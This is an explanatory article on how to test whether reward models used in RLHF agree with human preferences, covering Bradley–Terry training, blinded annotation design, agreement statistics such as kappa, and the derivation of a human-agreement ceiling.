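# Testing whether reward models agree with human preferences

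## Reward models and the question of agreement

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people like more. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on reward models because no one can write a formula for what makes an explanation clear or a limerick funny, even though almost anyone can pick the better of two. A reward model learns from many such choices how to score new answers without asking a person.

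The natural way to test whether a reward model's scores follow people's preferences is to show people pairs of answers, hide which system wrote each one, and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer they choose. People disagree with one another, which limits how well any reward model can do. The phrase "agreement with human preferences" also covers three different claims.

### Learning from pairs

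Reward models are important because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow users' requests. Next, people compare answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

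Each training example for the reward model has three parts: a prompt, an answer that someone preferred and an answer that the same person rejected. The developer usually starts from an existing language model and adds a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. At first the numbers are arbitrary. What ties them to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

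P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. (The basic formula has no room for a tie, though extended versions do.)

Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. For each pair the developer computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the formula predicted what the person did:

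loss = −log P(preferred over rejected)

If the person chose the answer that scored 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If they chose the other one, it is 1.31. The training algorithm changes the network's weights to reduce the loss. The push on the score difference equals one minus the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Surprising choices therefore move the scores most, and choices that the model already predicted with confidence hardly move them.

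*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, 0.73 is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would pick A. If the differences follow a standard normal curve instead, as in a still older model by the psychologist Thurstone, the same difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.84. The choice of curve changes the probability but not the order of the two answers, and Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model only has to get the order right to improve a language model's answers.

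A single score has no meaning by itself. Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. The usual training data only compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 10 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 10 from the score of every answer about tax law without changing its loss. A score of 2.0 for a recipe and 1.0 for some tax advice therefore doesn't show that the recipe is the better answer. Sun and colleagues think the restriction to one prompt is unnecessary, and argue on theoretical grounds that comparisons across prompts would train better reward models. Such comparisons would also put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

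### Putting the scores to work

In RLHF, the reward model scores answers in place of a person, including a very large number that no human will read. Training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy for what people like, and optimising hard for a proxy tends to give poor results.

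In best-of-n, the system samples n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. This process doesn't change the language model. A related method, rejection sampling, trains the language model on the highest-scoring answers.

Lambert illustrates rejection sampling with five prompts, each with four scored answers. Picking the best answer to each prompt requires only the order of answers within that prompt. Picking the five highest scores overall selects two answers from the third prompt (0.9 and 0.7) and none from the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6. This treats a 0.7 on one prompt as better than a 0.6 on another, but ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts.

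### Scalar models, generative models and judges

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs a number. A generative reward model first writes a judgement, such as a critique or a list of criteria, and then gives a score or picks a winner. An LLM judge does something similar, but it is a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers rather than one trained as a reward model.

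Authors classify these models differently. *RightDiff* (2026) keeps the three families apart. Lambert uses "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" interchangeably, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the LLM judge as the most common kind of generative reward model. The distinction is useful when testing agreement because a developer can retrain a reward model on more human choices, but would usually fix a poor judge by improving the prompt or switching to a different model.

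A reward model's verdicts can improve while the reasons it gives for them become less accurate. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model to list criteria, compare two answers on each criterion and then name a winner, and checked it against human feedback. Reinforcement learning on the final verdict alone raised the share of correct verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9%. Over the same training, accuracy on the individual criteria, which were supposed to lead to the verdict, fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A test that records only the verdict cannot detect this decline. The criterion figures are less reliable than the verdict figures because another language model converted the annotators' feedback into the reference judgements.

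Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail the others on reward-model tests, but this depends heavily on the test. In results compiled by Chen and colleagues, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8% on RewardBench, a widely used collection of test pairs, against 86.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o used as a judge. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style can sway the verdict, GPT-4o leads by 72.5% to 67.3%. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared verdicts with votes from the public. GPT-4o and the best scalar model nearly tied, picking the human favourite in 67.7% and 66.6% of pairs respectively. All these models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to which type leads now, but they show that a ranking of reward models on one test need not hold on another.

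### Three questions under one name

In the most literal sense, a reward model agrees with human preferences when, given two answers to a prompt, it gives the higher score to the one people prefer. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model does this. Random guessing would have an expected accuracy of 50%.

A different claim is that a reward model ranks whole systems as people do. If the answers in a set of pairs come from twenty chatbots, both the reward model's verdicts and the human votes can be used to rank the chatbots. The two rankings can match well even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y on 70% of prompts, and a reward model gets a random third of its verdicts wrong. It will still favor X on about 57% of prompts (two-thirds of 70% plus one-third of 30%), so X still ranks above Y. In the data of Frick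 and colleagues, the best scalar model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with only two-thirds of individual votes, yet its ranking of twenty systems had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

Averaging over many pairs corrects the ranking only if the errors don't consistently favor particular systems. A reward model that always overrates one chatbot's style will rank that chatbot too high however many pairs it judges. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on 4,000 contests among nine systems. Agreement on single verdicts was weak, with a median kappa of 0.217, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' rankings of the systems varied from very good to nearly useless. Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings pair by pair, was 0.889 for the best two judges and 0.167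 for the worst, which corresponds to roughly 2 and 15 of the 36 possible system pairs in the wrong order. According to the study, the ranking statistic alone cannot distinguish random errors from systematic ones with only nine systems.

The claim that matters most to a product's users is that they will like its answers after a developer has used the reward model for selection or training. Good average accuracy does not establish this, because selection and training both favor high-scoring answers, including those that don't deserve their scores. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a flaw that people hate, and the reward model mistakenly scores those answers above all others. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so pairwise accuracy barely drops. But best-of-100 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers, would return a flawed answer 63% of the time.

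The three questions can therefore have different answers, and evidence on one is only indirect evidence on the others. Frick and colleagues trained versions of one language model with nine reward models and put the results to blind public votes. Pairwise accuracy best predicted how the trained models fared, while agreement on system rankings predicted almost nothing. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) conclude from their own training runs that a high accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results.

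Developers face all three questions at different times. Someone who uses a reward model to compare chatbots during development needs its rankings to be right. Someone choosing a reward model for RLHF or best-of-n needs to know what people will think of the result, and would ideally find out by running the whole process with every candidate and asking users. Frick and colleagues call that prohibitively expensive. In practice, the developer tests each candidate on stored pairs, which is cheap, and hopes the results predict what users will think. If they don't, the developer finds out only after an expensive training run has produced a chatbot that people like less even though it scores better.

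### The kinds of test

Paid annotation is the oldest source of human choices. A company or research group hires people to read two answers and mark the better one, often under written guidelines. Researchers use these labels to train reward models as well as to test them. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections are the largest recent human preference datasets open to others.

Public voting sites collect preferences from visitors instead of hired annotators. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees two answers from anonymous, randomly chosen systems, and votes based on their own idea of what makes an answer good. Frick and colleagues built their human-preference test from 16,038 such pairs, with votes from 6,120 people and prompts in more than 121 languages.

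Constructed pairs don't need human voters, because the researcher designs them so that one answer is right and the other is wrong. In one part of RewardBench 2, for example, the prompt includes an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", and a small program checks which answers obey it. Malik and colleagues prefer tests with a known right answer because, they argue, human preference labels are subjective. But such tests also assume that people would choose the right answer if they saw both. Frick and colleagues, who use both kinds of test, note that correctness and human preference do not always match.

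Creative and other long writing often has no right answer to use in building a pair of responses. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. No program can check which poem is better, so tests on stories and other long pieces depend on readers, who have more text to read and more reasons to disagree.

The most direct test, and the rarest, is to use the reward model to select the best of n responses or train a new model, then ask people to judge the results. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 votes over six days for their trained models, and limited the test to nine reward models because of the cost.

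## How a blinded comparison is set up

A developer might want to know whether a reward model ranks answers as people do on six types of prompt: coding, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, advice and creative writing. Most of the effort in setting up the comparison goes into removing influences on people's choices other than the quality of the answers.

### Prompts and answers

The developer first draws a fixed number of prompts of each type, because a random sample of users' requests might contain hundreds of factual questions and only six requests for poems, too few to measure agreement on poetry.

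The prompts must also be new to the reward model, because a model that trained on the same prompts and human choices can score well by memorisation. Deleting only exact duplicates misses reworded copies, while deleting everything similar would throw out most requests for a short story. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, used a compromise to keep test prompts out of the data they trained language models on, which is a related problem. They deleted a training prompt if it matched a test prompt exactly, or if the two shared runs of words and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a name. The filter removed 27 of 12,999 prompts, all of them writing prompts.

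The next step is to choose the systems that will answer. With only two chatbots, the test would mostly measure whether the reward model ranks those two as people do. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected answers from about 30 models in more than ten families for *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, a test of reward models on Chinese legal tasks. But when the models vary in strength, a reward model could gain accuracy by favoring the style of the strong ones, whatever the answer contains. In their data, strong commercial models wrote a larger share of the preferred answers, and mid-sized models appeared more often among the rejected ones. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which one system wrote both answers would expose a reward model that does this.

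An LLM judge may also favor its own answers. Huang and colleagues looked for this bias, but every judge they list picked its own answers less often than it would have if it had followed the human-verified labels.

### Hiding and shuffling

Before annotators read a pair of answers, the developer removes anything that identifies the system, including any line in which an answer names its maker. Otherwise some annotators will vote for a brand they trust. The developer also hides the reward scores, because an annotator who knows that one answer scored 2.0 and the other 1.0 is likely to look for reasons why the first is better. This effect, which psychologists call anchoring, would make the reward model appear to agree with human preferences more than it does.

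Anchoring can also be indirect. For most of the legal tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first graded the answers against criteria that legal annotators had written. Five master's students in law then checked which answer in each pair was better. For legal drafting, where the background documents are long, the students could also read Gemini's reasoning. Annotators judged 5% of the pairs again in a double-blind check and agreed with one another about 80% of the time. Agreement was 96% on drafting and 65% on legal analysis. It seems unlikely that drafting is the easiest task to agree on. If the annotators in the recheck could also see Gemini's reasoning, that could explain part of the difference. Chance may also explain part of it, because the samples are tiny (11 matches in 17 pairs would give the 65%).

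The developer also randomises which answer appears on the left. If one system's answers always appeared there, an annotator's habit of picking the left answer would look like a preference for that system. Randomising stops the habit from favouring either system, but it still produces wrong labels. Suppose a tired annotator picks the left answer without reading in one pair out of ten. Half of those choices are right by luck, so 5% of the labels are wrong, and even a perfect reward model would lose 5 points of pairwise accuracy.

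LLM judges can also have position bias. Developers can control for it better than by tossing a coin to choose the order, because they can run the judge on each pair in both orders without the first verdict affecting the second. Huang and colleagues average the two results. Weng and colleagues count the pair as a tie if the verdict flips. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't affect its scores.

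### The question and the annotators

"Which answer is better?" leaves a lot to the person answering. Weng and colleagues asked annotators to pick the answer that better satisfied the prompt, considering instruction following, completeness, coherence, factuality, helpfulness and writing quality. Annotators could also call a tie. (Some studies also ask how strong the preference is.)

The wording of the question can change the result on the same pairs. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) asked three professional annotators seven questions about each of 500 pairs of stories. One story came from a language model they had trained to write fiction, the other from the same model before that training. The trained model won 70.5% of the time on overall quality, but only 61.5% on coherence. A reward model's accuracy could therefore differ noticeably depending on which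 of these two questions it is tested against.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends designing annotation in rounds. The developer collects a first batch with checks built in, looks for pairs whose labels change with the framing of the question and for criteria that annotators interpret differently, then revises the instructions and collects again. This is sensible as long as the developer finalizes the question before looking at the reward model's accuracy. Otherwise, the developer could easily keep revising until the reward model looked good.

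Several people should judge each pair, because when a reward model disagrees with a single label, either the model or the annotator could be wrong. If each annotator independently picks the answer most people would choose 80% of the time, a majority of three picks it about 90% of the time. Real annotators share tastes and overlook some of the same things, so the gain is probably smaller. In the story comparison, any two of the three annotators agreed on 76.8% to 84.8% of pairs, and all three agreed on 70.8%.

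Some annotators don't read carefully, and trick pairs can catch them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors, even though they were told to judge facts independently of the request. Asking separately about accuracy and style therefore does not guarantee separate judgements. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a quick overall impression, which then influences their other judgements.

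Finally, the developer scores the same pairs with the reward model and computes its accuracy for each prompt type. The reward model must score exactly the text the annotators read. One writing benchmark that Motwani and colleagues use, Creative Writing v3, cuts stories to 4,000 characters before an LLM judge compares them. If annotators read whole stories but the reward model scored only the openings, they might disagree because of the endings.

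### What blinding cannot remove

Even when a chatbot's name is removed, an annotator who uses it every day may recognise its style, such as its headings or its tendency to open with a compliment. The developer can at least ask annotators afterwards to guess which chatbot wrote each answer. If they guess better than chance, the blinding was incomplete.

Blinding also leaves the length of each story visible. Motwani and colleagues tested whether their trained model won more often when its stories were longer. They found a slight tendency in favour of shorter stories, but it was not statistically significant (z = −1.01, against a threshold of ±1.96). This is evidence only against large effects. If half the stories were longer and half shorter, a gap in win rate below about 8 points would not reach significance with 500 pairs.

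Confident tone is harder to deal with, because it affects whether annotators notice errors. Hosking and colleagues gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either with authority or with caution and uncertainty. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. An instruction to sound unsure might change how many errors a model actually makes, so the researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

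Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary answers, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this is weaker evidence because good answers may simply sound more confident. The researchers also admit that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023. Still, the comparison of error counts is hard to explain without some effect of tone. In a separate part of the study, the researchers found that factual errors lowered overall quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

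This can distort a reward model's measured accuracy. For example, annotators might choose a confident answer that gives the wrong date for a treaty over a hesitant one that gives the right date. A reward model that scores the hesitant answer higher is then marked wrong, while one that favors the confident answer is marked right. Adding annotators won't help if they all make the same mistake. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and properly motivated annotators, among other remedies. For factual prompts, giving annotators time and sources to check the claims would also help.

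### Which pairs to compare

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on the pairs used to test it. If the developer picks two systems at random for each prompt, many pairs will match a strong model against a weak one, and those are easy to judge. Two answers from the same model are usually closer in quality, so accuracy on them tends to be lower. Best-of-n and RLHF require the reward model to compare answers from the same model, so a developer who plans to use it for either should test it on such pairs.

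It should ideally be the right model, too. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with what happens when RLHF changes a language model until its answers no longer resemble the ones people compared. New comparisons are expensive, so the method reweights old ones when training the reward model:

weight = [P_new(A) × P_new(B)] / [P_old(A) × P_old(B)]

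P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the changed and the original language model would write each answer. If the changed model is twice as likely as the original to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. One could in principle use the same weights to update an old test set. With long answers, though, the probabilities can differ so much that a few pairs dominate the result.

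The developer also has to decide how many answers to collect for each prompt. In simulations with a fixed budget of comparisons, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more answers per prompt made accuracy a better guide to best-of-n results, though the benefit faded quickly when the budget was small. It found no significant advantage for reinforcement learning. The simulations generated the annotators' choices from a reference reward score using the Bradley–Terry formula.

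Filtering pairs can inflate a reward model's score. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the better answer scored at least 10% higher with the automatic scorer and ranked in the top half. They then dropped every pair on which the human annotator disagreed with that scorer, about 20% of those checked. A reward model that copied the automatic scorer's choices would therefore get 100% on the final test, despite disagreeing with people on the dropped pairs. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.85% on the remaining, fairly clear-cut pairs.

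A developer choosing between two reward models can save a lot of labelling by asking people only about pairs on which the models disagree. If both models score the same answer higher, the human label cannot change which model is ahead. Suppose models X and Y disagree on 20% of a large pool of pairs, and people agree with X on 60% of a random sample of those disagreements (ignoring ties). X leads by 20 points on those pairs (60% to 40%), and therefore by 4 points across the whole pool (20% of 20).

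This gives the gap between the models but not the accuracy of either. For that the developer also needs labels on some pairs where they agree. Say people label 200 disagreement pairs and 100 agreement pairs, and both models are right on 75% of the latter. Simply pooling the 300 labels gives X 65% and Y about 52%. Weighting each group by its true share gives:

X = 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 60% = 72%

Y = 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%

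The unweighted figures understate both models and more than triple the gap.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects the pairs on which two reward models differ most, so a small number of labels may be enough to rank the models. But the ranking is based on unusual cases, and reweighting can't recover the models' overall accuracy from them. Reweighting requires every pair to have had some known chance of selection, and a rule that takes only the most extreme pairs gives the rest no chance.

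A test set built with methods for choosing training pairs would also need reweighting, because pairs that are useful for training a reward model need not be typical of the pairs it will face. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, favor a varied set of pairs with moderate differences in reward. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that its adaptive method, Swiss InfoGain, gets more information from each human choice than random sampling does when the budget is small.

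### How many pairs

If a reward model agrees with people on a proportion p of n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70% agreement, 100 pairs give about ±9 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, so 400 give about ±4.5. The developer with six prompt types pays this price six times, and a comparison between two types is less certain still, because both figures have errors:

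| Pairs per type | Total for six types | Margin for one type | Margin for the gap between two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | ±12.7 | ±18.0 |
| 100 | 600 | ±9.0 | ±12.7 |
| 400 | 2,400 | ±4.5 | ±6.4 |
| 900 | 5,400 | ±3.0 | ±4.2 |

With 600 pairs in all, the overall score has a fairly small margin of error, ±3.7 points. But a 12-point gap between two categories, such as 76% on coding and 64% on creative writing, would still be within the margin of error for the difference. The chance that at least one of the six categories' intervals misses the true value is also about 26%.

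Adding pairs shrinks these margins much more than having extra people judge each pair. If three people judge the same 100 pairs, they produce 300 judgements, but those judgements are not fully independent. Pairs built from the same prompt are not fully independent either, so the developer should compute the margin from variation between prompts.

Human judging takes a lot of time. Huang and colleagues report 560 hours of human checking for a final set of 1,331 pairs, or about 25 minutes per pair. At that rate, three annotators each judging 2,400 pairs would need 3,000 hours in total. Everyday prompts take much less time than Chinese legal documents, but the time required still helps explain why many studies stay small.

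Comparing two reward models takes fewer labeled pairs if both score the same ones. Suppose X gets 74% right and Y gets 70% on the same 400 pairs. If these results came from two separate samples, the 4-point gap would have a margin of error of ±6.2 points, which is inconclusive. But both models scored the same easy pairs and were judged against the same odd labels, and a paired test takes this into account. The standard choice, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs on which exactly one model was right. Suppose X alone was right on 28 pairs and Y alone on 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so the evidence for X is fairly strong.

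The same accuracies can also come from a split of 68 to 52, which would not be unusual for two equally good models. The two percentages alone therefore aren't enough to tell which reward model is better, and a study that compares several should report how often each pair disagreed.

### Blinded checks in recent studies

Weng and colleagues followed most of the procedure in their human check. They took 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks and, for each prompt, paired a language model's answer with one from the same model after training on their reward. Three annotators compared the anonymous answers in random order. By majority vote, the trained model won 76 of the 150 pairs, lost 13 and tied 61. Four LLM judges, also by majority, gave it 95 wins, 20 losses and 35 ties.

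Wins outnumber losses by almost six to one in the human votes, so the direction is clear, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. One annotator called a tie on 34% of pairs and another on 46.7%, and 50 prompts per benchmark are too few to draw separate conclusions about each one. Weng and colleagues recruited the annotators internally as unpaid, non-expert volunteers, and they describe the exercise as a diagnostic check.

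The story comparison by Motwani and colleagues is larger and used professional annotators. Its 70.5% win rate has a margin of error of about ±4 points when calculated from the 500 pairs rather than the 1,500 judgements. Agreement among the three annotators was moderate (kappa = 0.548), which the researchers consider normal for creative writing.

Both studies tested whether people preferred a model after training. Neither reports pairwise accuracy, meaning how often the reward was higher for the answer people chose in these pairs. Researchers could calculate it without new human labels by scoring the stored answers with the reward and comparing the scores with the votes.

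## How agreement is calculated, and how high it can go

Pairwise accuracy covers only decisive pairs, where the human label marks one answer as better. Frick and colleagues, for example, exclude every comparison that the voter called a tie. If a reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score in 140 of 200 decisive pairs, its accuracy is 70%. How good that is depends on how often the model would match people by chance and how often people agree with one another.

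### Correcting for luck

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels and discounts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here are the same 200 pairs, sorted by whether the reward model and the person favoured the left or the right answer:

| | Person chose left | Person chose right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left scored higher | 80 | 28 | 108 |
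| Right scored higher | 32 | 60 | 92 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The reward model and the person agree on 80 + 60 of the 200 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. The reward model favoured the left answer in 54% of pairs and the person did so in 56%. If their choices were independent, they would still agree with probability 0.54 × 0.56 + 0.46 × 0.44, or about 0.505. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39.

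When answers are in random order and there are no ties, chance agreement is close to 0.5 and kappa is roughly twice the accuracy minus one, so kappa adds almost nothing to accuracy. It adds more when the labels name the systems instead of the sides their answers appear on. Suppose people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y on 70% of prompts, and a reward model always scores X higher. Its accuracy is 70%. With left and right as the labels, its kappa is 0.4. With X and Y as the labels, chance agreement is also 70% and kappa is 0, because the model doesn't distinguish the prompts where people preferred Y from the rest. A kappa is hard to interpret unless the study reports how it labelled the answers.

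Ties can also lower kappa. The votes in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* include no ties, but the LLM judges could call one, so each tie counts as a disagreement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite called a tie in 14.9% of contests and had a kappa of 0.302. If left and right were about equally common, it must have picked the voter's favourite roughly 70% of the time when it named a winner, and its kappa on those contests alone would be about 0.4. A scalar reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so its kappa isn't directly comparable with that of a judge that can call ties.

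Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairings that match, averaged over all answer pairs, and chance agreement comes from how common each label is overall. If three annotators are unanimous on 60 of 100 answer pairs and split two to one on the other 40, one pairing in three matches on each split pair. Observed agreement is then 0.60 + 0.40/3, or about 0.73, and if the annotators choose left and right equally often, kappa is 0.47.

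Weighted kappa measures agreement on graded labels, such as a five-step scale from "left much better" through "tie" to "right much better". It equals one minus the ratio of the average penalty for disagreement to the average penalty expected by chance. With quadratic weights, the penalty is 1 for labels one step apart, 4 for two steps, 9 for three and 16 for four. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report quadratic weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 among the annotators of two preference datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. The measure penalizes "left much better" against "left slightly better" as much as "left slightly better" against "tie", even though the first two labels have the same winner.

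### Deriving the human ceiling

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. A reward model has to favour one of them, and its best choice is the more popular answer. It then matches the label of a randomly chosen person with probability

m = max(p, 1 − p)

Two randomly chosen people agree if both pick A or both pick B, which has probability

a = p² + (1 − p)²

If people split 80 to 20, m is 0.80 and a is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. In general, 2a − 1 = (2m − 1)², so m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

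A test averages over many pairs, and some divide people much more than others. Call the average of a over all pairs A, the human–human agreement, and the average of m the human ceiling. Two facts pin the ceiling down to a range. On every pair m is at least as large as a, because a is a weighted average of m and 1 − m. And since the square-root curve bends downwards, an average of square roots can't exceed the square root of the average (this is Jensen's inequality). So

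A ≤ human ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

When A = 0.73, 2A − 1 is 0.46, its square root is 0.678, and the upper end of the range is 0.839. The best possible reward model would therefore score between 73% and 84%.

Where the ceiling falls in that range depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, human–human agreement is 73%. The ceiling is also 73%, because no model can average better than 50% on the split pairs. If every pair splits people 84 to 16, human–human agreement is again 73%, but a model that always picks the more popular answer gets 84%.

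Collecting three labels per pair instead of two doesn't help to tell these cases apart. Three people all agree with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), and two people agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so either figure can be calculated from the other. A fourth label does help, because two-two splits would occur on about 20% of pairs in the first case and 11% in the second.

The inequality dates from long before reward models, when Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied a rule that gives a new item the label of the most similar known item. With enough data, the copied label behaves like a second person's opinion on the same item, so the rule errs as often as two people disagree. Cover and Hart showed that this error rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error rate any method could achieve. Setting R to one minus the human ceiling gives the upper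 end of the range. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the result without the original restrictions on the data, also using Jensen's inequality.

Studies sometimes report only the upper end. *TripScore* (2025), which deals with travel planning, assumes that each item has one true label and that annotators find it with the same probability r every time. With K possible labels its formula is

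r = (1 + √((K − 1)(K·A − 1))) / K

and for two labels this reduces to the upper end above. *TripScore* uses three labels and an agreement of 71.7%, which gives r ≈ 0.84. But some items are surely harder than others, and if so the formula is too generous. The premise of one true label is also doubtful for preferences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements in their data come from individual taste rather than from annotators' mistakes.

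The range itself depends on fewer assumptions. It holds whether people disagree because of taste or carelessness, but annotators must label independently and can't call a tie. If they discuss a pair before choosing, they will agree more often than p² + (1 − p)², and the estimated ceiling will be too high. The agreement rate must also come from the same kind of people as the test labels, so a rate measured among law students doesn't give a ceiling for votes by visitors to a public website. The ceiling applies only to a model that has no information about who is choosing. A model given the information that a particular user hates long answers could exceed it.

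### Beating human–human agreement

If a reward model scores 78% when two people agree 73% of the time, that does not show that it has better judgement than people. In the earlier case, where every pair splits people 80 to 20, two people agree on 68% of pairs, while a model that always favours the popular answer matches 80% of labels. The model's 12-point lead arises entirely because either of two people may depart from the popular answer, whereas only the person can when the model is compared with one person.

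*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about essay grades. The weighted kappa between two human graders is generally lower than the highest value a program could reach, and noisier grading should widen the gap.

Calling a model better than people requires a standard other than their labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) considers questions that have a true answer but only human labels to test against. It proves that, under one condition, a model's agreement with the labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. For a choice between two answers, the model must be right more often than not on the items that people labelled wrongly. A reward model that shares its annotators' bias toward a confident tone could easily fail this condition. The theorem also doesn't apply where there is no true answer, which may be the case when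 comparing two poems.

### Measuring confidence with the Brier score

Accuracy treats a narrow win and a landslide alike. But the Bradley–Terry formula turns each reward margin into a probability, and the Brier score tests those probabilities. It is the average of

(predicted probability that A wins − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.25. A prediction of 95% adds 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Tripling all of a reward model's scores would leave its accuracy unchanged but turn every 73% prediction into a 95% one, so the Brier score can detect overconfidence that accuracy misses. Frick and colleagues use it at the level of whole chatbots, to check whether a reward model is too sure that one is better than another.

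Disagreement limits this score too. A model that predicts p exactly still has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) on each pair, which averages to (1 − A)/2 over all pairs. For A = 0.73, the limit is 0.135. Human–human agreement therefore gives a single number for the best possible Brier score, but only a range for the best possible accuracy.

### One person's label or a majority vote

A reward model's score also depends on how many people vote on each label. If 70% of people prefer A in every pair, a model that always picks A matches one person's label 70% of the time, the majority of three people 78% of the time and the majority of five 84% of the time. An accuracy of 78% against majority votes may therefore be no better than 70% against single votes, so the two belong in separate columns of a results table.

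*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect for language models that sort texts into categories, using Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Alpha was 0.08 higher on average when the models were compared with the label chosen by at least two of three human coders than when they were compared with individual coders.

Some studies take one annotator's agreement with the majority as the ceiling. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated designs. Their "single-rater ceiling" is 0.741, compared with 0.611 for a small model they trained on the designers' choices and less than 0.55 for nine existing systems. The single-rater figure is a useful reference point, but a model could exceed it. In the 70–30 example, a sixth person would match the majority of five only about 63% of the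 time, compared with 84% for the perfect model. A rater who is one of the five would match it about 75% of the time, because their own vote helps decide the majority. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates its upper bounds in a similar way and warns that models may exceed them, though it attributes this to errors in the estimates.

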